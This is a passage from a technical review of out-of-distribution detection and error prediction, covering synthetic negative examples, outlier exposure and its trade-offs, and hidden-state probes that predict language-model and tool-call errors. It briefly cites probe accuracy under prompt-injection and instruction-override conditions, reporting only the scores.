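To test whether the detector had merely memorised the 90 kinds of object, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 that also occur in the test sets and trained it again. AP fell by 1.5 points on RoadObstacle, 0.2 on RoadAnomaly and 1.5 on LostAndFound. Removing 20 kinds that occur in none of the test sets lowered AP by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 points respectively. Grounding DINO lost more on LostAndFound, with a drop of 3.6 points without the overlapping kinds and 4.1 without the non-overlapping ones. Seeing the test objects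 in training therefore seems to matter little, and the loss of variety may matter more.

de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, got a similar result with Cityscapes photographs. They painted in either 80 everyday kinds of object or 25 that might plausibly turn up on a street, then tested on generated images of the same 25. Training on the 25 gave a higher AUPR with one segmentation method and a lower one with another.

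These tests are easier than they sound because about 60 of the 90 entries in the SynOE-OD list are animals. The 20 removed kinds include eleven animals, so about 50 remain in the training data, and most test species probably still have close relatives there. A stricter test would hold out a whole group. One detector would be trained without animals and tested only on animals, and another would be trained without furniture and debris and tested only on those. If both still detected the group they were trained without, they would have learned something broader than what animals look like.

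### Traces of the generator

Diffusion models can leave faint regular patterns in the texture, or a slight seam where the generated region meets the photograph. If every generated object in training is labelled unknown, a detector can lower its loss by learning to recognise these traces. The table shows how such a detector would differ from one that recognises novelty.

| Object | Novelty detector | Trace detector |
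|---|---|---|
| Photographed car | accepts | accepts |
| Generated car | accepts | flags |
| Photographed deer | flags | accepts |
| Generated deer | flags | flags |

Suppose one detector recognizes unfamiliar objects and another recognizes only generated pixels. Both get a perfect score on a test that uses only photographed cars and generated deer. Their results differ only on generated cars and photographed deer. De Jorge and colleagues therefore also painted known objects into their test images, so that a model couldn't pass by separating generated pixels from real ones.

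SynOE-OD finds real unknown objects, so it can't rely on the generator's traces alone, but it may rely on them partly. With longer training, the ResNet-50 detector's AP on known objects rose from about 34% to 41%, while its AP on LostAndFound fell from 36.1% after one pass through the data to 27.5% after four. The detector may have been gradually fitting the generator's traces, fitting the nuImages cameras, or forgetting what it had learned before. Measuring AP on new generated objects after each pass would narrow this down. If that AP kept rising while AP on real unknown objects fell, the detector would be specialising in generated objects, and images from a different generator could then show whether traces were the cause.

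An experiment by de Jorge and colleagues gives clearer evidence. They used generated animals to teach segmentation models six new classes, then measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. On Cityscapes images with generated animals, DeepLab v3+ scored 84.1% and Segmenter, a transformer, scored 82.3%. On real photographs of the same kinds of animals, DeepLab v3+ scored 30.4% and Segmenter 92.4%. DeepLab v3+ could learn these classes, since it scored 80.6% after training on real photographs. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that weaker models may overfit to "brittle patterns in generated data". But the real photographs also differ from street scenes in other ways, and DeepLab v3+ handled even known objects badly in them, so traces of generation are probably only part of the problem.

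The obvious remedy is to include generated known objects in training, with their correct labels. In the same experiment, DeepLab v3+ trained on Cityscapes alone scored 42.2% on known classes in the real photographs. Adding generated animals lowered the score to 35.8%, and adding generated known objects as well raised it to 53.6%. These results are consistent with the model having begun to associate generated pixels with animals, though the greater variety of cars and people would also help.

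Ilyas and colleagues had suitable examples but discarded them. When Stable Diffusion painted a new car instead of a penguin, they restored the original photograph. Keeping the generated car with the label "car" would have taught the detector that generated texture is not a sign of novelty.

*Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reduces a related problem by changing what an image shows while keeping incidental features close to those of the source photograph. The classifier then trains on both versions, so those features don't reveal which one is the negative. But only the negative has passed through the generator, so any trace the generator leaves would still reveal it.

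Sampled features can also carry traces of how they were made. In many networks, the penultimate features come after a ReLU and are never negative, but samples from a normal distribution can be negative. A model trained on these samples might learn to react to negative values, which the features of a real deer would never contain. Setting negative values to zero before training would show how much the method depends on them.

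Ye and colleagues avoid this by using real features as negatives. They take these features from patches of familiar photographs where the model gives the correct class a very low probability, and train the network to respond less strongly to them. On CIFAR-100, this cut the share of outliers that the energy score accepted from 69.4% to 35.2%. However, the method can also treat part of an object, such as a car door, as background if the model fails to recognise it.

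### Known objects among the negatives

Contamination of this kind is common in generated images. When Stable Diffusion painted over 9,952 cars in the nuImages photographs, it produced another car in 1,307 cases (13%). Checking that the region contains an object doesn't catch this, so Ilyas and colleagues gave Grounding DINO the names of both the intended object and the original, such as "penguin" and "car", and looked at which one it matched to the region.

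Without this correction, about 3.4% of the cars in the training set would be labeled "unknown". That was enough to lower AP on cars from 54.7% to 51.0%. A drop in accuracy on the class that the generator was supposed to replace is therefore a useful warning sign of mislabeling, but an average over all classes could hide it.

The opposite mistake, leaving an unknown object such as a penguin unlabelled, does even more damage because the detector learns to treat such objects as background. Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 generated objects in the images but deleted their labels. AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0% for the ResNet-50 detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% for Grounding DINO. Removing the same objects from the images had lowered AP by less than a point.

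SynOE-OD's automatic check drops the box if Grounding DINO finds nothing in a painted region. This is correct when the region is an empty patch of road. But if the region holds an object too strange for Grounding DINO to recognise, the object stays in the image without a label, and the detector learns to ignore the kind of object it most needs to find.

Choosing negatives by class name is a weaker safeguard. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) pasted in only objects from classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows and sofas. That works for objects cut from labelled photographs, but a text prompt doesn't guarantee what a generator will produce. SynOOD leaves the main object out of its prompts and uses the gradient of the classifier's energy to push the image away from the known classes. But as in an adversarial attack, this might fool the classifier while leaving the main object, such as a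 panda, recognisable. SynOOD doesn't separately check for this.

Du and colleagues may have trained on contaminated negatives when they used boxes that a detector had matched to no known object. The AUROC was 66.0% with random boxes and 77.3% with the boxes most likely to be background. Both were worse than the 83.7% from the energy score without outlier training. They attribute the lower scores to the boxes being too similar to familiar data. Many of the boxes probably contain part of a car or a person, which would explain why choosing the clearest background helped.

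The most direct test is to have people inspect a random sample. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) illustrates the effort of building a clean set by hand. It generated 23,040 street images with unknown objects and manually selected 656 of them. It then compared models' scores on both sets with their scores on real unknown objects to check whether the generated images were a fair substitute.

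### Negatives that are too easy

A negative that the model already confidently rejects produces almost no gradient, so the model learns very little from it. Noise can also be useless because the classifier memorises its pattern, as happened in outlier exposure.

Easy negatives can still help, so it is important to compare against a simple baseline. When Du and colleagues replaced their sampled outliers with random noise in feature space, AUROC was 86.0%, compared with 83.7% for the energy score and 88.7% for VOS. Noise alone therefore gave almost half of the improvement. Similarly, in SynOOD, images generated directly from the negative labels, without trying to keep them near the familiar photographs, lowered FPR95 from 25.4% to 21.9%, while the near-boundary images lowered it to 14.3%.

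More realistic negatives don't help on every test. De Jorge and colleagues compared objects painted into the scene with objects of the same classes cut from COCO and pasted in, often at the wrong size or with the wrong lighting. On Lost & Found, where real obstacles lie on streets like those in Cityscapes, AUPR was 8 to 11 points higher with painted objects than with pasted ones for all three segmentation methods. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, whose photographs look less like Cityscapes, it was 2 to 10 points lower for all three. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the difference in setting limits the benefit of realism, but that wouldn't by itself explain why painted objects did worse than pasted ones.

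Developers can check for easy negatives before training by scoring the generated images with the existing detector. If the detector already ranks nearly all of them as more suspicious than familiar images, they are unlikely to add much. A generated image that the detector scores as familiar may be an excellent hard negative or one of the 1,307 cars, and developers can tell which only by checking its content.

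## What does training on negatives cost, and what can it not fix?

Even clean, varied negatives can make a classifier worse at recognising its ordinary mistakes. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR classifiers with and without outlier exposure, which used 300,000 web images that showed none of the CIFAR classes. They then used the maximum softmax probability to separate right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, and measured FPR95, the share of wrong answers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of right ones. Outlier exposure raised FPR95 by 3.6 to 8.6 points for all three networks on both datasets.

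### Why ordinary mistakes become harder to find

Zhu and colleagues found that outlier exposure makes a classifier much less confident about images it gets right. The harm must come from some correct answers losing more confidence than the mistakes do, because lower confidence would do no harm if the images kept the same confidence ranking.

Lowering the confidence of a few correct answers can raise FPR95, the share of mistakes accepted when 95% of correct answers are kept, much more than it lowers AUROC. Suppose a classifier gives 18 correct answers a confidence of 0.99 and two others 0.90 and 0.60, while its five mistakes get 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. Keeping 19 of the 20 correct answers requires a threshold of 0.90, which lets through one of the five mistakes. Now suppose outlier exposure lowers the correct answer at 0.90 to 0.65, perhaps because the photograph has a background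 common among the outliers. The threshold falls to 0.65, and four of the five mistakes get through, but AUROC drops only from 95% to 92%. The results for WideResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 look similar. FPR95 rose from 30.2% to 38.8%, while AUROC fell only from 93.14% to 93.09%.

Zhu and colleagues trace the problem to the network's features. They divided the average distance between images of the same class by the average distance between class centres, and found that outlier exposure lowers this ratio. Tight, widely spaced clusters leave room for unfamiliar inputs between them. But a cat image misclassified as a dog sits in or near the dog cluster, and tightening that cluster can pull it closer to the real dogs. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed the whole training objective, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tighter clusters.

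### Mixing outliers with familiar images

Their remedy, OpenMix, adds a reject class and blends each outlier x̃ with a familiar image x:

x_mix = λx + (1 − λ)x̃.

The target assigns a probability of λ, the familiar image's share of the blend, to that image's true class and 1 − λ to the reject class. A blend of 60% cat and 40% outlier has the target "60% cat, 40% reject". The method draws λ at random, usually between 0.3 and 0.7. At run time, the confidence score is the highest probability among the original classes.

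The blends show the network inputs that only partly support a known class, which ordinary training rarely does. The reject class takes up the remaining probability, so the network doesn't have to spread it over the other known classes. The two parts need each other, as these FPR95 figures (%) for ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-10 show:

| Training | ResNet110 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.3 | 30.2 |
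| Reject class, unmixed outliers | 40.0 | 30.1 |
| Mixed outliers, remainder spread over known classes | 61.8 | 49.7 |
| OpenMix | 39.6 | 22.1 |

Spreading the remaining probability over the known classes is far worse than using no outliers, which is good evidence that the equal-probability target causes much of the harm. Blending with random noise also gave a notable improvement, though real images worked better. The content of the outliers therefore seems to matter less than the target.

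OpenMix keeps only part of outlier exposure's improvement on new classes. The next table compares the two methods for WideResNet, again using FPR95 (%). The figures for new classes are averages over six test sets.

| Training | CIFAR-10 mistakes | CIFAR-10 new classes | CIFAR-100 mistakes | CIFAR-100 new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 40.8 | 56.6 | 77.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8 | 3.5 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
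| OpenMix | 22.1 | 16.9 | 55.0 | 68.9 |

Whether OpenMix or outlier exposure misses fewer failures depends on the ratio of unfamiliar inputs to ordinary mistakes. With WideResNet on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure misses fewer once unfamiliar inputs outnumber mistakes by about 1.25 to 1. With ResNet110, where OpenMix accepts 39.7% of new-class images and outlier exposure accepts 5.3%, one unfamiliar input for every four mistakes is enough. These ratios are rough because they ignore differences in accuracy and use separate thresholds for the two kinds of failure.

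*Open-world Machine Learning*, a 2024 review by Zhu, Ma and colleagues, repeats an earlier warning from the same first author that popular OOD methods often make ordinary mistakes harder to detect. Wan and colleagues replace the uniform target with a softened prediction. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best softened target shrinks the differences between a model's predictions less than a uniform one does. But they study new classes, so the proof doesn't establish how a softened target affects the detection of ordinary mistakes.

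A method can also avoid the conflict by leaving the classifier unchanged. Shin and Kim do this without any negatives by combining softmax confidence with feature distance. Their combined score ranked errors at least as well as softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and changed image conditions. The gains can be tiny, though. For two versions of the same vision transformer, AUROC rose by 0.42 and 0.08 points, with the smaller gain on the version where softmax alone already scored higher.

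### Accuracy in changed conditions

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier itself less accurate. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without it. They tested both versions on familiar classes from two other image collections and on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these tests.

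In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss under random noise, but only on some datasets. Their table includes their own remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL). The last column gives the percentage of new-class images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones.

| Familiar data | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | New classes accepted |
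|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | outlier exposure | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | DUL | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | ordinary | 85.2 | 74.8 | 58.2 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | outlier exposure | 84.9 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | DUL | 85.7 | 75.6 | 49.1 |

Accuracy on clean test images hardly changes, so a developer who checks only those could miss a 15-point loss. On ImageNet the loss disappears, but most of the benefit does too.

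Zhang and colleagues explain the loss with a lower bound. For a classifier with K classes,

loss on shifted images ≥ C − √(2(L_out − log K)) − 2d.

L_out is the outlier-exposure loss on new-class inputs, and log K is its smallest possible value. The distance d measures how differently classifiers of the chosen type can behave on shifted images and new-class inputs, and C depends on the same types of data and classifier. As training pushes L_out towards log K, the square root shrinks and the minimum loss on shifted images rises. The bound matters most when d is small, because then a classifier with low confidence on new objects will probably also have low confidence on familiar objects in fog.

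The theorem is about loss, which can rise without accuracy falling. For example, a classifier that gives "car" a probability of 30% and nine other classes less than 8% each has a high loss on an image of a car in fog, but still labels it correctly. The theorem therefore makes the fall in accuracy unsurprising, but the evidence for that fall is experimental.

The amount of outlier training matters too. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a very small weight on the outlier loss (0.0005) cut the share of new-class images accepted from 35.2% to 8.4%, while errors on noisy images rose from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times larger lowered the first figure only to 5.6% but raised the second to 18.5%. Most of the detection gain came at the lowest weight, and most of the damage after it. (The error rate before outlier training is lower here than in the main comparison, so the two sets of figures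 don't match exactly.)

DUL avoids the loss by separating uncertainty about which class is correct from uncertainty about the class probabilities themselves. The network outputs a positive number α_k for each class, and the probability of class k is α_k divided by the total. Outputs of 90 and 10 give the same probabilities as 9 and 1, but the larger total means the network is more certain of those probabilities. On outliers, DUL trains the network to be less certain of the probabilities and penalises changes to their values. The alarm then uses the uncertainty about the probabilities.

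OpenMix also avoids the loss of accuracy. It raised WideResNet's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 75.6% to 88.3%, averaged over 15 corruptions at five strengths, although mixing images during training may account for much of the gain. The loss of accuracy thus comes from particular targets, not from the use of outliers itself.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, describes a possible trade-off between classification and detection when the two share a network. An error predictor with its own weights avoids this trade-off. Besnier and colleagues froze the main model after finding that training it on attacks lowered its accuracy, and no choice of negatives can change a frozen model's answers. The predictor might still get worse at ordinary mistakes, but its right-or-wrong target doesn't require equal probabilities across the known classes, the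 part of outlier exposure that did the most damage in the OpenMix experiments.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues make a more basic objection to detectors built on a classifier. A classifier learns whatever helps it tell its own classes apart. One trained on cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes both from airplanes, and may confidently label an airplane "cat" if the airplane shares a feature that cats have and dogs lack. Softmax confidence reflects how uncertain the classifier is among the known labels, and feature distance measures how unusual the features are, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

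Their simplest demonstration is a ResNet-18 trained on only cats, trucks and airplanes, which was 95% accurate on those classes. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because training had not required it to learn what distinguishes the two. The Mahalanobis distance therefore separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

One experiment tested how much information larger models retain by giving a detector an unfair advantage. A linear "oracle" was trained on features from four ImageNet classifiers to separate familiar images from images in the same out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset used to test it. It still couldn't fully separate the harder datasets from the familiar images. Even with features from DINOv2, a much larger model pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on the hardest dataset was more than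 five points below perfect.

Li and colleagues go too far in calling this shortfall irreducible. The oracle shows only what a linear boundary can achieve, and a curved one might do better. For example, if familiar features filled a disc and unfamiliar ones formed a ring around it, a linear classifier would do no better than guessing, while distance from the centre would separate them perfectly.

The same paper also found that the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average when it used only the feature directions most useful for a given OOD dataset. But the useful directions differed between datasets. With a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes, made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals. A developer therefore can't choose the right directions without knowing what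 kinds of unfamiliar inputs the model will receive.

### How much of this applies to error prediction?

Part of the critique is weaker when the aim is to catch wrong answers. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a classifier is unsure about familiar photographs that contain several objects, which were hard to tell apart from new classes (AUROC of only about 0.6). But an error predictor may be right to give an ambiguous familiar image a high score. Li and colleagues also criticize detectors for accepting sentence pairs from SNLI when the model was trained on Multi-NLI. Both datasets use the same three labels, so the model may well have answered many of those pairs correctly.

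Some defenders of OOD detection would redefine it. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes Averly and Chao's proposed criterion, which uses the model's own predictions and covers both new classes and covariate shifts. This brings OOD detection close to error prediction, but it doesn't help with confident mistakes on new classes, and Li and colleagues found many of these. Across 14 ImageNet models and three OOD datasets, softmax confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

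A second reply is that classifiers do better in practice than the argument implies. The survey notes that a model's ability to detect new classes can be highly correlated with its accuracy on known ones. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in 54 models, although it weakened on ImageNet-OOD above about 75% accuracy. A classifier trained to distinguish a thousand classes, including many dog breeds, has to learn far more about animals than one trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes. So the objection is strongest for main models with few classes, and a road model with 19 classes, none of them animals, is closer to that case.

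The most direct recent response to the critique, *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), partly supports it. The paper measured how a model's internal representation of an input shifts when parts of the model are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with examples of the unfamiliar class distinguished that class from familiar inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector fitted only on familiar data matched it. The information was usually present, but detectors needed negative examples to use it. The gap was sometimes small. For memos held out of a document classifier's training, the linear classifier scored 0.985, compared with 0.937 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

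Balachandran also found that some apparent failures are errors in the test. A detector scored 0.326 on those memos because the original test labeled them unfamiliar, although both the classifier and the detector had trained on them. After retraining without the memos, the detector scored 0.911. This error does not explain the bad result on the dogs, which were absent from training.

### Can a second network learn what the first ignored?

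The overlap between cats and dogs in the classifier's final features limits any predictor that reads only those features. A predictor that also reads the photograph can learn to detect the dog's muzzle even if the classifier discarded that information, but only if its training examples make the muzzle useful for predicting errors.

Li and colleagues argue that a detector should estimate the probability that an input is OOD, which depends on the density of unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Training on negatives does estimate a quantity of this form. With equal numbers of familiar inputs and negatives, and leaving ordinary mistakes aside, the ideal output is

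p_neg(x) / (p_neg(x) + p_in(x)).

Training on negatives teaches the detector to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but the negatives' density, p_neg, is only a stand-in for the unknown density of future unfamiliar inputs. If the negatives all lie on one side of the familiar data, the detector can still confidently accept an unknown object on the other side.

The negatives also determine which features are worth learning. For the cat, truck and airplane model, a predictor could flag house numbers without learning what separates a cat from a dog, but it would have to learn more about cats to flag foxes. An adversarial attack on a cat photograph leaves a recognisable cat, so training on it can teach the predictor about disturbances but little about other animals. Ordinary mistakes may not teach a predictor to make much use of the photograph, since ObsNet gained little from access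 to it when trained without attacks.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The network learned from pixels, so it was free to use any visual feature. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The experiment used only two kinds of negative, and earlier results with broader collections were much better. But *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) attributes much of outlier exposure's success on standard benchmarks to an overlap between its training outliers and the test images, as measured by distances between their features.

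*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 methods on photographs of skin lesions that contained ink marks or colour charts. Detection was usually better when the mark was similar in colour to the lesion. When the colours were dissimilar, AUROC was lower by an average of 7.1 points for detectors that used the classifier's internal features and 1.5 points for those based on its confidence. Five other detectors were separate from the classifier, read the image itself and trained on no real outliers. Their AUROC fell by 6.8 points on average, but the size of the drop varied widely, and one detector based on a diffusion model showed no drop in any of the skin tests.

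These misses matter for error prediction because the classifier's accuracy was about 9 points lower on images with black ink and 20 points lower on those with purple. Anthony and colleagues therefore argue that a detector should flag such images even though the lesion still has a correct label. Access to the pixels didn't reliably solve the problem. A direct test would be to train two error predictors on the same coloured marks, one reading the image and the other only the classifier's features, and compare them on colours neither had seen.

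## Do error predictors for language models carry over to new kinds of failure?

Error predictors for language models are usually much smaller than ObsNet. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that reads hidden states and estimates the probability that the model's answer, or its call to an external tool, is wrong. The most common kind is linear. For a hidden state z, it outputs

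p(wrong) = σ(w · z + b),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on examples labelled right or wrong, while the language model stays frozen. The model computes z anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost.

Probes can work well on problems like those they were trained on. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 100 maths problems to predict whether a model's step-by-step solution would reach the right answer. On 200 other problems, the probe for a three-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.95. Probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

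Suppose an agent books train tickets by calling a booking tool, and its probe was trained on calls with the wrong date. The agent might make a new type of error on the same kind of request, such as inventing a parameter the tool doesn't have. Or it might make the familiar error on a new kind of input, such as a hotel booking. The coverage argument applies to both shifts, because the training data doesn't determine the probe's output on either. But the probe could still handle them if different errors moved the hidden state in similar directions.

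### New types of error

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, tested the first shift. They ran 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each task describes one or more tools and makes a request that requires one. They dropped the four least accurate models from the probe analysis.

They then divided the errors into two groups. The first contained wrong values, missing parameters and syntax errors. The second contained unnecessary calls, invented tools or parameters, and values of the wrong data type. For many models, probes trained on either group detected errors in the other with an AUROC above 0.75. Scores were about 0.05 to 0.1 higher for the 70-billion-parameter models than for those with about 8 billion. A different grouping gave similar trends. Yeats and colleagues suggest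 that the probes learn general features of correctness, and that larger models represent these features more abstractly.

However, the test involves few errors. The most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, made only 66. By the published percentages, 41 were in the first group, including 31 wrong values, and 25 were in the second, including 21 wrong data types. For this model, the experiment therefore mostly measures transfer between these two kinds of error.

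The errors are also concentrated in two programming languages:

| Language of the tool | Tasks | Errors by watt-tool-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 600 | 18 |
| Java | 100 | 35 |
| JavaScript | 50 | 13 |

A detector that flagged every Java and JavaScript task would catch 48 of the 66 errors and flag 102 of the 684 correct calls, giving an AUROC of about 0.79. If both groups of errors are concentrated in these languages, a probe could exceed 0.75 on new types of error just by recognising the language. Repeating the transfer test on the Python tasks alone would show how much this affects the results.

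Probes can detect errors without this shortcut. On about 35,000 Python tasks from the Glaive dataset, probes for five models scored between 0.92 and 0.98, but they had trained on the same types of error they were tested on.

The number of errors available to a probe may also affect its score. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 47% of the leaderboard calls wrong, and its probes scored 0.90 to 0.95. Hermes-3, which starts from the same base model but has extra training in tool use, got 16% wrong, and its probes scored 0.72 to 0.83. Yeats and colleagues attribute this difference to the extra training. Having fewer errors could also explain it, since Hermes-3's probes had about 123 errors for training and testing, compared with 352 for Llama's. Most of Llama's errors were also of one type, which may have made them easier to detect.

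Perplexity, which is high when a model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote, is a useful comparison because it requires no training on errors. On all error types together, its AUROC averaged 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter ones. Probes still did better, but for large models, an AUROC above 0.75 on a new type of error isn't by itself strong evidence that a probe has learned something general.

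### Familiar errors on new inputs

The same paper tested the second shift by training probes to recognise wrong values on Glaive and testing them on the leaderboard, and vice versa. Even at the best layers, AUROC was only about 0.70 to 0.75, far below the scores within Glaive. Some of the drop may be because errors on the leaderboard are harder to detect, even for a probe trained on it.

Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, changed the inputs more drastically. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. They trained probes only on ordinary runs, then tested them on other tasks under ordinary conditions and three adversarial ones. A tool call counted as wrong if it did not match the benchmark's reference.

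They compared the probes with token entropy averaged over the tool call. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and, like perplexity, requires no training on errors. The table gives AUROC.

| Condition | GLM 9B, probe | GLM 9B, entropy | Qwen 7B, probe | Qwen 7B, entropy | Qwen 14B, probe | Qwen 14B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.695 | 0.736 |
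| Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Instructions overridden | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.431 | 0.758 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.731 | 0.759 |

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's score falls from 0.695 under ordinary conditions to 0.431 when the instructions are overridden. It then ranks wrong calls as slightly safer than right ones, while entropy still scores 0.758. The other two probes lose only 0.08 and 0.05 under the same condition, and all three stay within 0.04 of their ordinary scores under the remaining conditions. The probes' scores are modest even under ordinary conditions, and entropy beats them in all twelve comparisons.

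Bhandari and Lingthep made 72 statistical comparisons between the probes and three simpler scores, including entropy. After they corrected for the number of tests, only six were significant, all for the 14-billion-parameter model with overridden instructions. These six tests confirm that the probe was worse than entropy in that condition, but they don't test the size of its fall from 0.695, because they make comparisons only within one condition. With a second, less strict method of estimating uncertainty, 22 of the 72 comparisons showed a difference.

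The way the probes were built may partly explain the collapse. They read the last layer just before the tool call began, whereas Yeats and colleagues read the end of the call and found that middle to late layers worked best. The training set was also small, with only 1,027 ordinary steps across all three models, and most predictions came from separate probes for each step of a task. A linear probe with thousands of weights can easily memorise so few examples.

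*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) shows that memorisation can be a problem even with much more data. Its probe, trained on 15,090 examples using a Qwen model of the same generation and size, had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training examples but only 0.801 on the test set. Compressing the hidden state to 512 numbers before training raised the test score to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on large weights worked about as well. The AgentDojo probes used neither, so a better-regularised probe might have kept working under the override.

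Overriding an agent's instructions may also change the errors it makes. If so, the experiment changes both the inputs and the errors, and the drop in the predictor's performance can't be attributed to unfamiliar inputs alone.

### From one dataset to another

Reasoning models often reach several intermediate answers before they settle on a final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. They used logic puzzles from KnowLogic and maths problems from GSM8K, MATH and AIME, listed here from easiest to hardest. The table gives AUROC for an 8-billion-parameter model and leaves out AIME, whose test set had only 30 problems.

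| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. The probe trained on logic answers is 0.05 worse on GSM8K and 0.10 worse on MATH than probes trained on those sets. It still tells right answers from wrong ones better in maths than in logic. A probe's raw score therefore depends heavily on how hard the test set is, so a transferred probe needs to be compared with one trained on the new data.

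The logic probe's probabilities transfer worse than its ranking. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy, was 0.05 on GSM8K and 0.03 on MATH for probes trained on those sets, but 0.17 and 0.19 for the logic probe. A threshold chosen on logic puzzles could therefore accept far too many or too few maths answers, even though the ranking is still useful.

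Probes may not transfer reliably between maths datasets for every model. An appendix table gives an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K for a probe trained on MATH with another model, QwQ-32B. But the table may contain mistakes, because it repeats the first model's scores for probes tested on the same dataset they were trained on.

Rathmayr and colleagues studied hallucinations, meaning statements that the supplied documents don't support. A separate "observer" model processes the documents, the question and the finished answer, and their probe uses the observer's hidden states rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. They trained the probe on six models' answers, in which people had marked the unsupported passages.

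This probe worked almost as well on text from a model it hadn't been trained on. Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. The probe transferred less well to HaluEval, a different collection of hallucinations. Across four observers, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89 on the original test set. On HaluEval, it was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The training data included no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores, but it did include summaries, so training on a task doesn't guarantee transfer to another dataset for the same task.

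Probes trained on matching examples did better than probes trained on more data of another kind. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 question-answering examples, which included no documents and were labelled by comparing each answer with a reference. The 15,090 matching examples gave better probes for all four observers, by at least 0.08 even after allowing for the largest difference in probe design.

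Older work found that even mistakes from other tasks could be useful. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) trained a small classifier on reasoning mistakes from outside the target task. It located mistakes better than a prompted large model, although large models were then poor at this.

### Several failures behind one label

A probe trained on right-or-wrong labels may miss some kinds of failure much more often than others, even on familiar data. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, sorted wrong solutions to hard maths problems by restarting the model from several points in each one. In some solutions, the model almost never solved the problem from any point. In others, the chance of success disappeared at one step. The rest were near misses, where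 a new attempt could still succeed from every point tested.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked right and wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.81. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted 81% of the wrong solutions lost at one step, about the same share of failures on nearly unsolvable problems, and 47% of near misses. A stricter cutoff would catch more of all three kinds of failure but also reject more correct solutions.

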